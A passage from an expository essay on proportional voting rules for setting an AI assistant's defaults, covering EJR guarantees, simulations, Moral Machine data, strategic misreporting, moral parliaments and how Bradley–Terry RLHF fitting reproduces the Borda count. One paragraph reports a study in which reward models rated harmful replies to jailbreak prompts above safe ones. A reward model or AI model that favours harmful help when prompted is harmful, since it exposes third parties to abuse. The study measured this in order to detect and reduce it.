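| PAV (offline) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sequential Phragmén can fail Weak EJR when groups overlap. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, ten people choose among A, B and C ten times. Three of them approve A and B, four approve A and C, two approve B and C, and one approves only B. Sequential Phragmén alternates between A and B, so the three who approve both approve every decision and everyone else approves five. Weak EJR requires at least one of the six people who approve C to approve six decisions, but each of them approves only five.

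The Method of Equal Shares can underrepresent groups that agree on early decisions but disagree on later ones. Suppose 70 of 100 people agree on all ten defaults. The other 30 agree on the first seven, but each wants something different on the last three. The 70 can always buy a decision at a lower price per person, so they win the first seven rounds and spend their whole budget. The 30 still have enough money between them for three decisions, but they no longer agree on any, and none of them can pay the price of 10 alone. The method stops, and most of the usual ways of filling the remaining rounds also favour the 70. The 30 are entitled to 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1, or two decisions, but get none. Sequential Phragmén would have given them the third and sixth rounds.

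This failure occurs only when the method stops early. If it makes all T decisions, the voters have spent all their money, so every group has paid for its share of the decisions and PJR holds.

PAV satisfies EJR because it chooses the outcome with the highest score, and any outcome that violates EJR can be changed to score higher. Suppose a group agrees in k rounds and EJR entitles it to a member who approves at least ℓ decisions, but every member approves fewer. Chandak and colleagues consider changing the decision in just one of those rounds to an option the whole group approves. They show that, averaged over the k rounds, this change raises the score by at least n/k², so in at least one round it must produce a higher score.

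Finding that score is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A simpler version starts with any set of decisions and changes them one at a time, stopping when no change would raise the score by at least n/T². It runs efficiently and still satisfies EJR.

For yes-or-no questions, all three rules meet a stronger standard than PJR if everyone takes a side. A group with a share α of the voters receives ⌊αT⌋ decisions that some member approves, as long as it agrees in at least that many rounds. If 40 of 100 people agree on seven of ten questions, PJR guarantees them two decisions, but these rules guarantee four. Three of the four are easy to provide because the group splits on the other three questions, so some of its members approve whichever answer wins.

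### What no online rule can do

Deciding round by round can waste chances to satisfy people. In another example from Chandak and colleagues, seven people make seven decisions. Five of them always agree. The other two agree with each other in the first two rounds but want different things after that. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares give the first five rounds to the larger group and one of the last two to each of the others. Giving the pair the first two rounds and the larger group the last five would be better, because the five would still have five wins each and the other two would have two each instead of one. A PAV outcome can never be improved in this way, with some people gaining and nobody losing. An online rule has no information in the first round about whether the pair will stop agreeing.

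Elkind and colleagues proved that no online or semi-online rule can satisfy EJR, so a group that wants this guarantee has to collect all the ballots first. It can do this for a document that sets out an assistant's rules, but not for decisions that arise one at a time.

It is less clear whether an online rule can satisfy Weak EJR. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) still listed the question as open in March 2026. Chandak and colleagues show that such a rule would also provide a method for electing committees that satisfies EJR and never removes a member when the committee grows. *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* (2025) describes finding such a method as a major open problem.

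People may also want to check whether a set of decisions is proportional without knowing which rule produced it. Elkind and colleagues proved that this is computationally hard in general for all four guarantees, because there are so many possible groups to examine. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) avoids this problem with a guarantee called EJR+, which is stronger than EJR but can be checked efficiently. If a company publishes its decisions but keeps its voting rule secret, outsiders could use EJR+ to test whether the decisions were proportional.

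### Lotteries and divided outcomes

These guarantees do not help with a single decision, because a 40 per cent share of one decision rounds down to zero. A group can still choose in proportion to support by holding a lottery. If it draws one of the 100 ballots on bluntness at random and follows it, the assistant will be blunt with probability 0.6 and gentle with probability 0.4. A randomly chosen person then gets their way with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.6 under majority rule. This loss of 0.08 per decision equals the fall from 6.0 to 5.2 approvals over ten decisions.

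A lottery is proportional only on average. If the 100 people held a separate lottery for each of the ten defaults, the 40 would expect to win four, the number that the three proportional rules guarantee them. But with lotteries they would win exactly four only 25 per cent of the time, and two or fewer 17 per cent of the time.

Borodin and Lueger study a rule under which voters take turns in a fixed order, each choosing an option that they approve. Every full cycle gives each voter one turn, so a group can fall short of its share only in an unfinished cycle, and the shortfall matters less over more rounds. With 100 voters and ten decisions, however, the first cycle is never completed, and the ten people who get a turn could all belong to the 60.

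Both methods can miss a good compromise. Suppose the assistant could also be frank but kind, and all 100 people would approve of that, although 60 would still rather have it blunt and 40 would rather have it gentle. If the group follows the first choice on a random ballot, it never picks the compromise. A better lottery sets the probabilities to maximise the sum, over all voters, of the logarithm of each voter's chance of an outcome they approve. With only the two original options, this means choosing x, the probability of bluntness, to maximise

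60 log x + 40 log(1 − x).

The maximum is at x = 0.6. When the compromise is available, it gets all the probability, because everyone is then certain to get an outcome they approve. This method is closely related to PAV, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U grows at about the same rate as the logarithm of U.

The same arithmetic applies if x is a share of the outcome instead of a probability. A city could spend 60 per cent of a grant on sport and 40 per cent on music, and an assistant could use emojis in 40 per cent of its replies. Dividing the outcome avoids the luck of a lottery, but it works only if each part is worth having. A partly built bridge is useless, and an assistant that switches unpredictably between blunt and gentle criticism might annoy all 100 people.

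### Simulated voters

The guarantees describe the worst case, so Chandak and colleagues ran experiments on more typical votes. They compared the three rules with taking turns and with approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins each round. Approval voting is the nearest equivalent of majority rule when there are many options. They also included two older rules, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus, which were designed to be proportional but meet none of the four guarantees.

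The researchers measured a voter's satisfaction as the share of decisions that the voter approved. They reported the average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the voter at the 25th percentile, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is zero when everyone is equally satisfied. In the example of ten defaults, the Gini coefficient is 0.40 under majority rule and 0.09 under the proportional rules.

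In the simulations, voters and options were points on a plane, and voters approved the options nearest to them. The voters stayed in place while new options appeared in each of 50 rounds. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials with 20 voters and 20 options per round. In these trials, two-thirds of the voters clustered in one part of the plane and one-third in another.

| Rule | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction a quarter of the way up | Gini coefficient |
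|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Approval voting | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Taking turns | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Approval voting always produces the highest average, but here it left the smaller cluster with almost nothing. PAV raised the smaller cluster's figure from 0.01 to 0.25 and reduced the overall average by only 0.05. Taking turns was about as equal as the proportional rules but much less efficient, because each person chose without considering what everyone else would accept.

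The difference was largest when voters formed four clusters, one with 40 per cent and three with 20 per cent each. The Gini coefficient was 0.54 for approval voting and 0.17 for PAV. The difference was smaller when two clusters of 60 and 40 per cent lay close together, with coefficients of 0.27 for approval voting and 0.19 for PAV. In that case Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus were more equal than PAV, at 0.14, so a rule without a formal guarantee can do well on ordinary votes, though a guarantee also covers unusual ones.

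### Real ballots

Chandak and colleagues then applied the rules to anonymised ballots from elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. American voters often use a single ballot to vote for federal, state and local offices and on yes-or-no proposals, so each ballot shows one person's views on many questions. In Shasta County, California, they studied 41 voting districts with an average of 1,682 voters and 32 contests.

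The existing system works much like approval voting, since the candidate or answer with the most votes wins each contest. In Shasta County, average satisfaction was 0.60 under the existing system, 0.58 under PAV and 0.55 under sequential Phragmén. Satisfaction for the voter at the 25th percentile was 0.25 under the existing system and 0.34 under both PAV and sequential Phragmén. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.22 under the existing system to 0.16 under PAV and 0.14 under sequential Phragmén. The results were similar but weaker in 14 Colorado counties, where PAV raised satisfaction at the 25th percentile from 0.24 to 0.29 and reduced the average from 0.58 to 0.57.

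Taking turns did better on these ballots than in the simulations. In Shasta County, it gave an average of 0.50 and a lower figure of 0.33. With about 32 contests and well over a thousand voters, only a small sample of people got a turn, so the method worked much like a lottery weighted by support.

These figures are good evidence that real disagreements allow a more equal result with little loss in the average. They are weaker evidence of how satisfied voters would be. The calculation gives a vote for president the same weight as one for a minor local office, and it treats each district as if it decided every contest alone. The researchers also had to treat elections for several seats on a board as if only one person could win. People might also vote differently if they knew their ballots would be counted under a proportional rule.

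### The Moral Machine experiment

The last experiment used virtual democracy, in which trained models vote on people's behalf. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should injure if it could not avoid a crash. Each person had compared only about 13 pairs of outcomes, too few to train an accurate model of that person. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained one model for each of 197 countries and gave each country one vote. For comparison, they trained a single pooled model on 100 answers from each country.

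Each trial had 100 rounds. In one version, the researchers drew the options at random from a pool of 240,000. In the other, they used only the 500 contested options, which are those the countries' models ranked most differently. The table shows the results when each round had 100 options and each country approved only its favourite. In each cell, the first figure is for contested options and the second for random ones.

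| Method | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction a quarter of the way up | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.39 / 0.68 | 0.15 / 0.08 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.75 / 0.91 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.08 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.15 / 0.07 |
| Approval voting | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.36 / 0.68 | 0.16 / 0.08 |
| Pooled model | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.36 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.08 |

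With random options, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The countries' models mostly agreed, so an option that suited the majority usually suited the rest too. Taking turns was the only rule that did much worse, with an average of 0.59.

On contested options in this setting, the pooled model made the same choice as approval voting in 87 per cent of rounds, as PAV in 76 per cent and as Perpetual Consensus in 61 per cent. Although it was trained on equal numbers of answers from every country, the pooled model behaved much like a majority vote and did not give each body of opinion proportional influence over the decisions. This is a concern for any system that fits one model to everyone's answers, including RLHF.

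The evidence that proportional rules made the countries more equal is weaker. Chandak and colleagues describe the proportional rules' Gini coefficients as much smaller, but the averages in this setting differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. PAV raised satisfaction at the 25th percentile of countries by 0.03 but lowered average satisfaction by 0.07. In another setting, where each country approved its top two of 50 options, the Gini coefficients were almost identical. A likely reason is that the countries did not divide into fixed camps. If different countries lose each time, majority voting already distributes the losses among them.

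The experiment also measured satisfaction by what each country's model would approve, rather than by asking people there what they thought of the decisions. A model of a whole country can hide large differences among its residents, so a minority spread across many countries might have no influence, even under a proportional rule.

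## Where proportional rules go wrong

Proportional rules treat every ballot as a preference, so if some ballots are mistakes, those ballots still determine a share of the decisions. Majority rule has a different fault, in that it overrules people who have made no mistake and simply want something else. The table compares the losses. The first row assumes 101 independent voters, each with a 0.6 chance of recognising an answer that is correct for everyone. The second uses the earlier groups of 60 and 40, who take opposite sides on ten matters of taste.

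| Situation | Majority rule | Each side decides in proportion to its votes |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Wrong about 2% of the time | Wrong about 40% of the time |
| Two fixed camps | The 40 lose all ten decisions | The 40 lose six and the 60 lose four |

The 40 per cent figure comes from following one randomly chosen ballot, which makes the group only as reliable as a single member. In the second row, sharing spreads the losses more evenly but increases the total.

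Rules that keep track of individual voters do much better on factual questions than a lottery, provided that errors are independent. Different people then lose each time, so nobody builds up much of a claim to win a later vote. Suppose the first two votes both split 61 to 40, and the second 61 come in proportion from both sides of the first vote. Under sequential Phragmén, the larger side's option scores about 0.026 in the second round and the smaller side's 0.035. The lower score wins, so the larger side wins again. These rules do worse when the same people keep making mistakes. If 60 people check a bank's full list of charges and 40 rely on a faulty summary, a proportional rule lets the 40 settle four questions out of ten, all of them wrongly.

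Peters makes a similar distinction in a proposal for combining several language models, which would vote on each token (a word or part of a word). A proportional rule suits models that represent different members of a committee or different ethical frameworks. If the aim is to avoid false statements, Peters suggests that majority rules may be more accurate, though nobody had compared the two. The hope is that models with the right answer will agree, while models that invent an answer will each invent a different one. This is doubtful because the models in Manrique and colleagues' tests often chose the same wrong answer.

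### Choices that cannot be divided

Suppose the 100 people must decide whether a company should publish its AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. Nobody can take the weights back once others have downloaded them. The decision also cannot be divided, so a 40 per cent share of it is worth nothing to the 40 people who oppose publication.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) discuss the same difficulty for one person who divides resources between moral theories according to their confidence in each. In one example, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path. You have 10 per cent confidence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. You could dangle George's legs over the track, so that he survives and only one stranger dies,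 but this is not a compromise because it still violates his rights.

A group can respond by treating the decision as one of a series, so that if the 60 publish the weights, the 40 get priority in later votes. This works if the 40 care about the later votes, but not if they expect publication to be catastrophic. The group could also hold a lottery, which would give the 40 a chance of stopping publication. Opinions differ on whether that is acceptable when the stakes are high. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that one of them finds it plausible to randomise in the trolley case and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

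### Policies that contradict each other

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a law that permits abortion for women born on even days of the month and forbids it for women born on odd days. He called such laws "checkerboard" laws and objected that no single moral outlook could justify them. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, replies that this law is instead wrong because there is no good reason to treat women differently according to their birthdays. An arbitrary line is acceptable when there is a good reason to draw one somewhere, as with the voting age. Marmor also denies that the law as a whole should express one coherent morality, because reasonable people hold conflicting moral views and a state that respects this should not try to impose one of them on everybody.

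Marmor's reply suggests that it is usually better to divide separate matters between the camps than to alternate on one matter. For example, an assistant that is always blunt and always uses emojis can give something to each camp while treating all users alike. But an assistant that answers questions about medication doses on 60 per cent of days, and refuses on the rest, treats people with the same question differently for no good reason.

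Proportional rules can also go wrong when each vote decides only a very small piece of text. In Peters's proposal, a model with little weight might begin a sentence, and the other models might then overrule it halfway through. A model instructed to use emojis might lose hundreds of votes and then stop proposing emojis because they would no longer fit the text. Voting on whole sentences would keep each sentence intact, but two models would rarely propose the same one, so the vote would miss much of their agreement.

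Opposing shares can also cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn equally between a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, she achieves nothing according to either theory. Spending it all on mosquito nets would be better according to both. In another of their examples, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Fully blocking one shaft saves the animals in it, but partly blocking both saves none.

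Kaczmarek and colleagues' solution is to treat the proportional split as a starting point for bargaining. Each theory owns a share of the resources, and the theories trade whenever both would gain. Let f, c and m be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and mosquito nets. In the example, the two theories value the result at

10f − 10c + 3m and 10c − 10f + 3m.

An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 to both sides. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over that split. Here the product is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets. Bargaining helps only when some option is better for both sides than the split, and the trolley case has no such option.

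Averaging the groups' standards would also produce a single consistent policy, but it can eliminate the minority's influence. If 60 people score emojis at −1 and 40 score them at +1, the average is −0.2, so an assistant that always picks the higher-scoring reply never uses emojis. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) models two groups of voters who score options by different standards. As the standards become directly opposed, the average moves towards the larger group's ranking and the smaller group's share of influence falls towards zero. The Borda count has the same effect.

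### Preferences with no claim to a share

Proportional guarantees depend on how many people agree, regardless of what they want. Suppose 5 of 100 users want an assistant to help them secretly track former partners. If the group votes on 100 such requests and the five always agree, the proportional formula entitles them to get their way on five of the votes.

Majority rule would refuse every request, but only because the five are a minority. If 60 people wanted help harassing the other 40, majority rule would grant it every time, and a proportional rule would grant it 60 per cent of the time. So under either rule, a group has to decide which options may appear on the ballot. Excluding options is compatible with a proportional rule's guarantees, because they cover only the options that remain.

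Deciding which options to exclude is hard because voters can describe anything they dislike as harmful. One reasonable test is whether an option would seriously injure someone who has not agreed to it. This test excludes tracking a former partner but allows swearing at a user who enjoys it. Satire that humiliates its target is harder to judge, and people will disagree about when to exclude it.

### Who counts, and for how much

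Proportional rules give each group a share based on its size, so someone must first decide whom to count. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone an AI system will affect. If that is too many people to ask, a developer could choose a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their votes. Small children and animals would need others to represent them.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal weights are not always fair. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of AI systems and adds that a system can treat everyone equally by ignoring them all.

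Conitzer and colleagues mention another possible reason for unequal weights: some raters influence others. This makes sense for questions of fact, because two people who copy the same source provide little more evidence than one. But it is a poor reason on questions of taste, since two friends who have talked each other into liking gentle criticism must both live with the result.

Proportional rules reward even a small number of fake accounts, while majority rule rewards them only if there are enough to change the winner. If the 40 create ten extra accounts, their share of the votes rises from 40 to about 45 per cent, which gives them about five more decisions in every hundred under a proportional rule. Under majority rule, ten fake accounts would gain them nothing, and they would need 21 to win every decision.

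Bachmann and colleagues want people to set the weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Someone still has to decide who chooses the council, but majority rule has the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer it.

### Gaining influence by misreporting

Rules that give priority to people who have won little give voters a reason to hide their wins. Suppose four people share an assistant, and all of them want it to write in plain English. They also vote on how it should criticize their work. Voters 1 and 2 want gentle criticism, voters 3 and 4 want blunt criticism, and ties go to bluntness. The group uses a round-by-round version of PAV, in which a voter's first win counts for 1 and the second for 1/2. If everyone is honest, plain English gives each voter a first win. Each vote on criticism then counts for 1/2, so the two sides tie at 1 each and the assistant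 is blunt.

If voter 1 pretends to oppose plain English, it still wins 3 to 1, but voter 1 counts as having won nothing, so their next ballot has a weight of 1. Gentle criticism then wins 1.5 to 1. The same lie works under sequential Phragmén, where gentleness would win with the lower score, 0.67 against 0.83 for bluntness.

In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) study this kind of manipulation, which they call free-riding, in two broad families of rules, one of which includes PAV. They use a similar example to prove that the only immune rule in either family is the one that adopts the most-approved option on each question separately.

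Free-riding can backfire, however. Under a sequential rule, a lie that changes one later result also changes other voters' priority in the rounds after it, so the liar may win fewer rounds than by voting honestly. Lackner and colleagues prove that, for many of these rules, working out whether a lie will help is computationally hard, even for someone who knows every ballot. In their simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant.

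*Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) proves that no rule for electing a committee of three or more from approval ballots can be proportional, immune to misreporting and weakly efficient at once. The theorem assumes that there are more candidates than seats and that the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats.

Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, found the same conflict when voters approve parties instead of candidates and the rule treats all voters alike. They then tried a weaker requirement, that voters who approve none of the winning parties cannot gain by lying. Within the family of rules that includes PAV, this led them to a rule that maximises the number of voters with at least one win. That rule allows nine decisions for the 60 and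 one for the 40, which is far from proportional.

The median has a similar drawback for numerical ratings. Suppose two raters give a reply 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but cannot move the median from 6. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far away the minority's rating is. In the example of 100-word and 300-word replies, the median is the majority's choice of 100 words.

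### Fixed limits and supermajorities

Several of these objections suggest using different rules for different parts of a decision. A group could first set fixed limits, such as a ban on helping people stalk others, and then divide the remaining choices proportionally. It would leave questions of fact, such as whether a reply misleads customers, to a majority vote or to experts.

Bachmann and colleagues propose a way to set limits before anyone puts an AI system into use. For example, people might accept a program that filters job applications only if tests show its bias is low enough. They could choose the tests with a rule that gives different groups fair representation, and set each pass mark at the median of the values people propose. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing method that chooses tests and pass marks jointly and guarantees fairness. People may also disagree about whether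 the finished system has passed.

Fixed limits work only if people can agree on them more easily than on the choices within them, and if the people who set them keep their own tastes out. If the 60 can ban emojis as "unprofessional", they can take back everything a proportional rule would have given the 40. Outsiders also need a say, since employers might accept a level of bias that job applicants would not. Even good limits can fail when effects add up, because a river may absorb the permitted waste from one factory but not from twenty.

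A group might require a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the vote, for irreversible steps. Suppose there are 101 independent voters, each with competence 0.6, so a step needs 68 votes to pass. A wrong step would then pass less than once in ten million times, compared with about 2 per cent of the time under simple majority, but a right step would pass only 8 per cent of the time. If right and wrong steps are equally likely beforehand, the stricter rule is better only when taking a wrong step is more than about 40 times as bad as missing a right one.

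This calculation assumes that doing nothing is safe, but delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a species dies out while a government debates how to save it. It also assumes that voters make errors independently. A false report that everybody has read could persuade enough of them to approve a disastrous step, however high the threshold.

When people want different things, a supermajority rule gives a minority a veto instead of a share of the decisions. If the 40 like things as they are, they can block every change the 60 propose. A high threshold also doesn't protect people who have no vote. For example, a town might agree unanimously to send its sewage to people downstream.

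### Letting each user choose

Personal settings avoid the need for a collective decision. In the example of ten defaults, they would give all 100 people everything they want.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could build separate AI systems for whole groups. Developers could define the groups in advance, for instance by country, or form them after seeing what people want. A dissatisfied group might pool its resources and build its own system. Conitzer and colleagues warn that systems with different goals may have to interact and could come into conflict.

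Individual choice depends on separate versions being affordable, and on people knowing what suits them and taking the trouble to choose. Anyone who leaves the settings alone gets the default, which somebody still has to select.

Proportional rules go wrong mainly when one user's choice affects other people. A user may be happy with an assistant that exaggerates in job applications, but this harms employers and honest applicants. Sometimes the users themselves lose. Suppose everyone sets their assistant to reserve tables at three restaurants and cancel two at the last minute. Each user gains from the extra reservations, whatever the others do, yet everyone finds it harder to get a table. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an "Each-We Dilemma". Personal settings therefore work well for emojis and blunt criticism, but users need a common rule for reservations.

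### The moral parliament

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can face a similar problem. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns to it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows their decision.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their version, the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a large party then has reason to bargain with a small one, because the small party might win the draw.

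Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent probability to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to one that includes pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that includes all animals, and 20 per cent to one that forbids eating pork. The most probable theory favours the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

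A lottery could still select an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates bargain as if a lottery will follow, but then adopt the option with the most votes. They accept that members of a real parliament would see through this. A real group could not rely on it for long, because once the majority knew it would always win, it would have no reason to bargain with the minority.

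The main rival approach multiplies an option's value under each theory by that theory's probability, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Like majority rule, it rarely divides a budget between options. Suppose Jane gives 60 per cent probability to a theory on which a dollar for deworming tablets is worth 5 and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 1, and 40 per cent to a theory that reverses those values. If she spends d dollars of every $100 on deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d, so under this approach she should spend it all on deworming.

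This approach also requires a common scale for different theories' values, and an improbable theory can dominate if the values it assigns are enormous. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes a principle for artificial agents, Proportional Say, under which a theory's influence depends only on its probability, not on the size of those values.

If a theory's influence depends only on its probability, there must be some other way to reflect which decisions matter most under that theory. Bargaining over several decisions at once provides one. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds two theories equally plausible. One gives most weight to the donation and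 favours reducing extinction risk, while the other gives most weight to not killing. If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each prevails on the decision to which it gives more weight. If they bargain over each decision separately, each is a coin toss.

The outcome therefore depends on how many decisions the parliament considers together. Newberry and Ord note that separate votes can also produce majority cycles. Considering a lifetime of choices at once would avoid both problems, but nobody can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest bundling all the decisions the person can make now. A group could likewise bargain over a whole document of rules for an assistant, but not over questions that nobody has foreseen.

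The parliament works only if a person can assign probabilities to moral theories and work out what each theory's delegates would accept in a bargain. Because the delegates represent theories, the people affected by the decision, such as George in the trolley case, have no delegates of their own. If a lottery decides and you have 10 per cent confidence in the theory on which you should push George, he has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

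## How AI training combines people's judgments

To train a model with RLHF, a developer must turn thousands of choices, many of them conflicting, into a single set of scores, which amounts to holding a vote. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the usual training methods apply the Borda count, a voting rule, even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences. The rule follows from a statistical assumption that closely resembles the premises of the jury theorem.

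### The Bradley–Terry assumption

The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers often use to fit the reward model, can also be written as

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The formula contains a score for each reply but nothing about the rater. Under the formula, all raters therefore respond to the same scores, and each is more likely than not to choose the higher-scoring reply. To fit the scores, the developer finds the values that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the observed choices. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the choices are independent given the scores.

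In a Bradley–Terry fit, the higher-scoring reply serves as the shared correct answer, and every rater has a competence above 1/2 by definition. A gap of 0.41 between two scores means a competence of 0.6, and 2.20 means 0.9. The fit assumes that raters are competent and independent, which someone applying the jury theorem would have to argue for.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, place reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a long tradition of treating people's rankings as noisy estimates of a common truth. They object that people who judge an AI system's behaviour may disagree because they hold different values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise describes standard RLHF as treating disagreement as noise around one fixed preference.

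If 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt criticism to gentle criticism, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whatever the reason for the split.

If training only maximises the score, the model is always blunt and the 60 get their way. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength τ, ideal training gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reply's score. Suppose the model was equally likely to be blunt or gentle before training. With τ = 1 it is blunt 60 per cent of the time after training, which happens to match the vote, but with τ = 0.1 it is blunt 98 per cent of the time.

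### How a second choice can win

Now suppose the raters also see replies with no criticism. The 60 rank blunt criticism first, gentle criticism second and no criticism last. The 40 rank gentle criticism first, no criticism second and blunt criticism last.

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Blunt criticism averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, gentle criticism 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and no criticism 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Gentle criticism wins, although 60 per cent of the raters put blunt criticism first.

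The Bradley–Terry fit produces the same order. With no criticism set at zero, gentle criticism scores 1.55 and blunt criticism 1.24. The table compares the raters' actual choices with the choices these scores predict.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first option | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt or gentle | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt or none | 60% | 78% |
| Gentle or none | 100% | 82% |

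No set of scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and they predict the wrong winner for the first comparison. A developer who checked these predictions against the votes would have some evidence that the raters do not share one set of preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the match with the Borda count holds in general. Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting scores make each option's total predicted wins against its rivals equal its total actual wins. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total. The scores therefore rank the options by actual wins, as the Borda count does.

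The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. If raters compare blunt with gentle criticism more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, blunt criticism gets the highest score instead. Real raters compare whichever replies a model produces, so the Borda count describes an idealised version of RLHF.

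Choosing gentle criticism is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank blunt criticism last. If the three options had a correct order, the Borda count would also be a good way to estimate it from raters who were barely better than chance. But the result depends on including replies with no criticism, which nobody ranks first. Without them, blunt criticism wins by 60 to 40. A developer could therefore change the assistant's tone by adding those replies to the comparisons, even if no rater changed their mind about bluntness.

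Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If more than 20 of the 60 pretended to like gentle criticism least, the average for gentle criticism would fall below 1.2 points and blunt criticism would win.

### Standards that the reward model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly improves its answers for most students but badly harms the few who need the money.

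Comparisons record which reply a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method using only anonymous comparisons can always rank replies by their average benefit.

They then tested whether a reward model can at least detect hidden context. They used comparisons published by Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

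Their alternative estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests raters applied different standards. Ranking replies by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The researchers tested reward models and did not train a chatbot with them. The conflicting standards came from the raters' instructions, so they did not test how well the method would detect raters with different values.

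### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

Under the Borda count, if every rater prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets more points. Ge and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry fitting can lose this property with a simpler reward model, in which each reply's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features such as length or politeness.

A reward model fitted to people's comparisons of replies can fail two conditions. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply ranks higher. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the fitted scores produce it. These failures have been proved for a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry.

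The proof's example has three replies on which the raters disagree, plus a near-copy of each. Every rater prefers one particular near-copy to its original. But the weights that fit the large differences between the three main replies also score that near-copy slightly below its original. Ranking the two wrongly barely worsens the fit because they are almost identical.

Ge and colleagues found a rule that satisfies both conditions. It is based on how many rivals each reply beats by a majority, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. Their results show that failures can happen but not how often. They did not test language models, whose reward models learn their own features during training.

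### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

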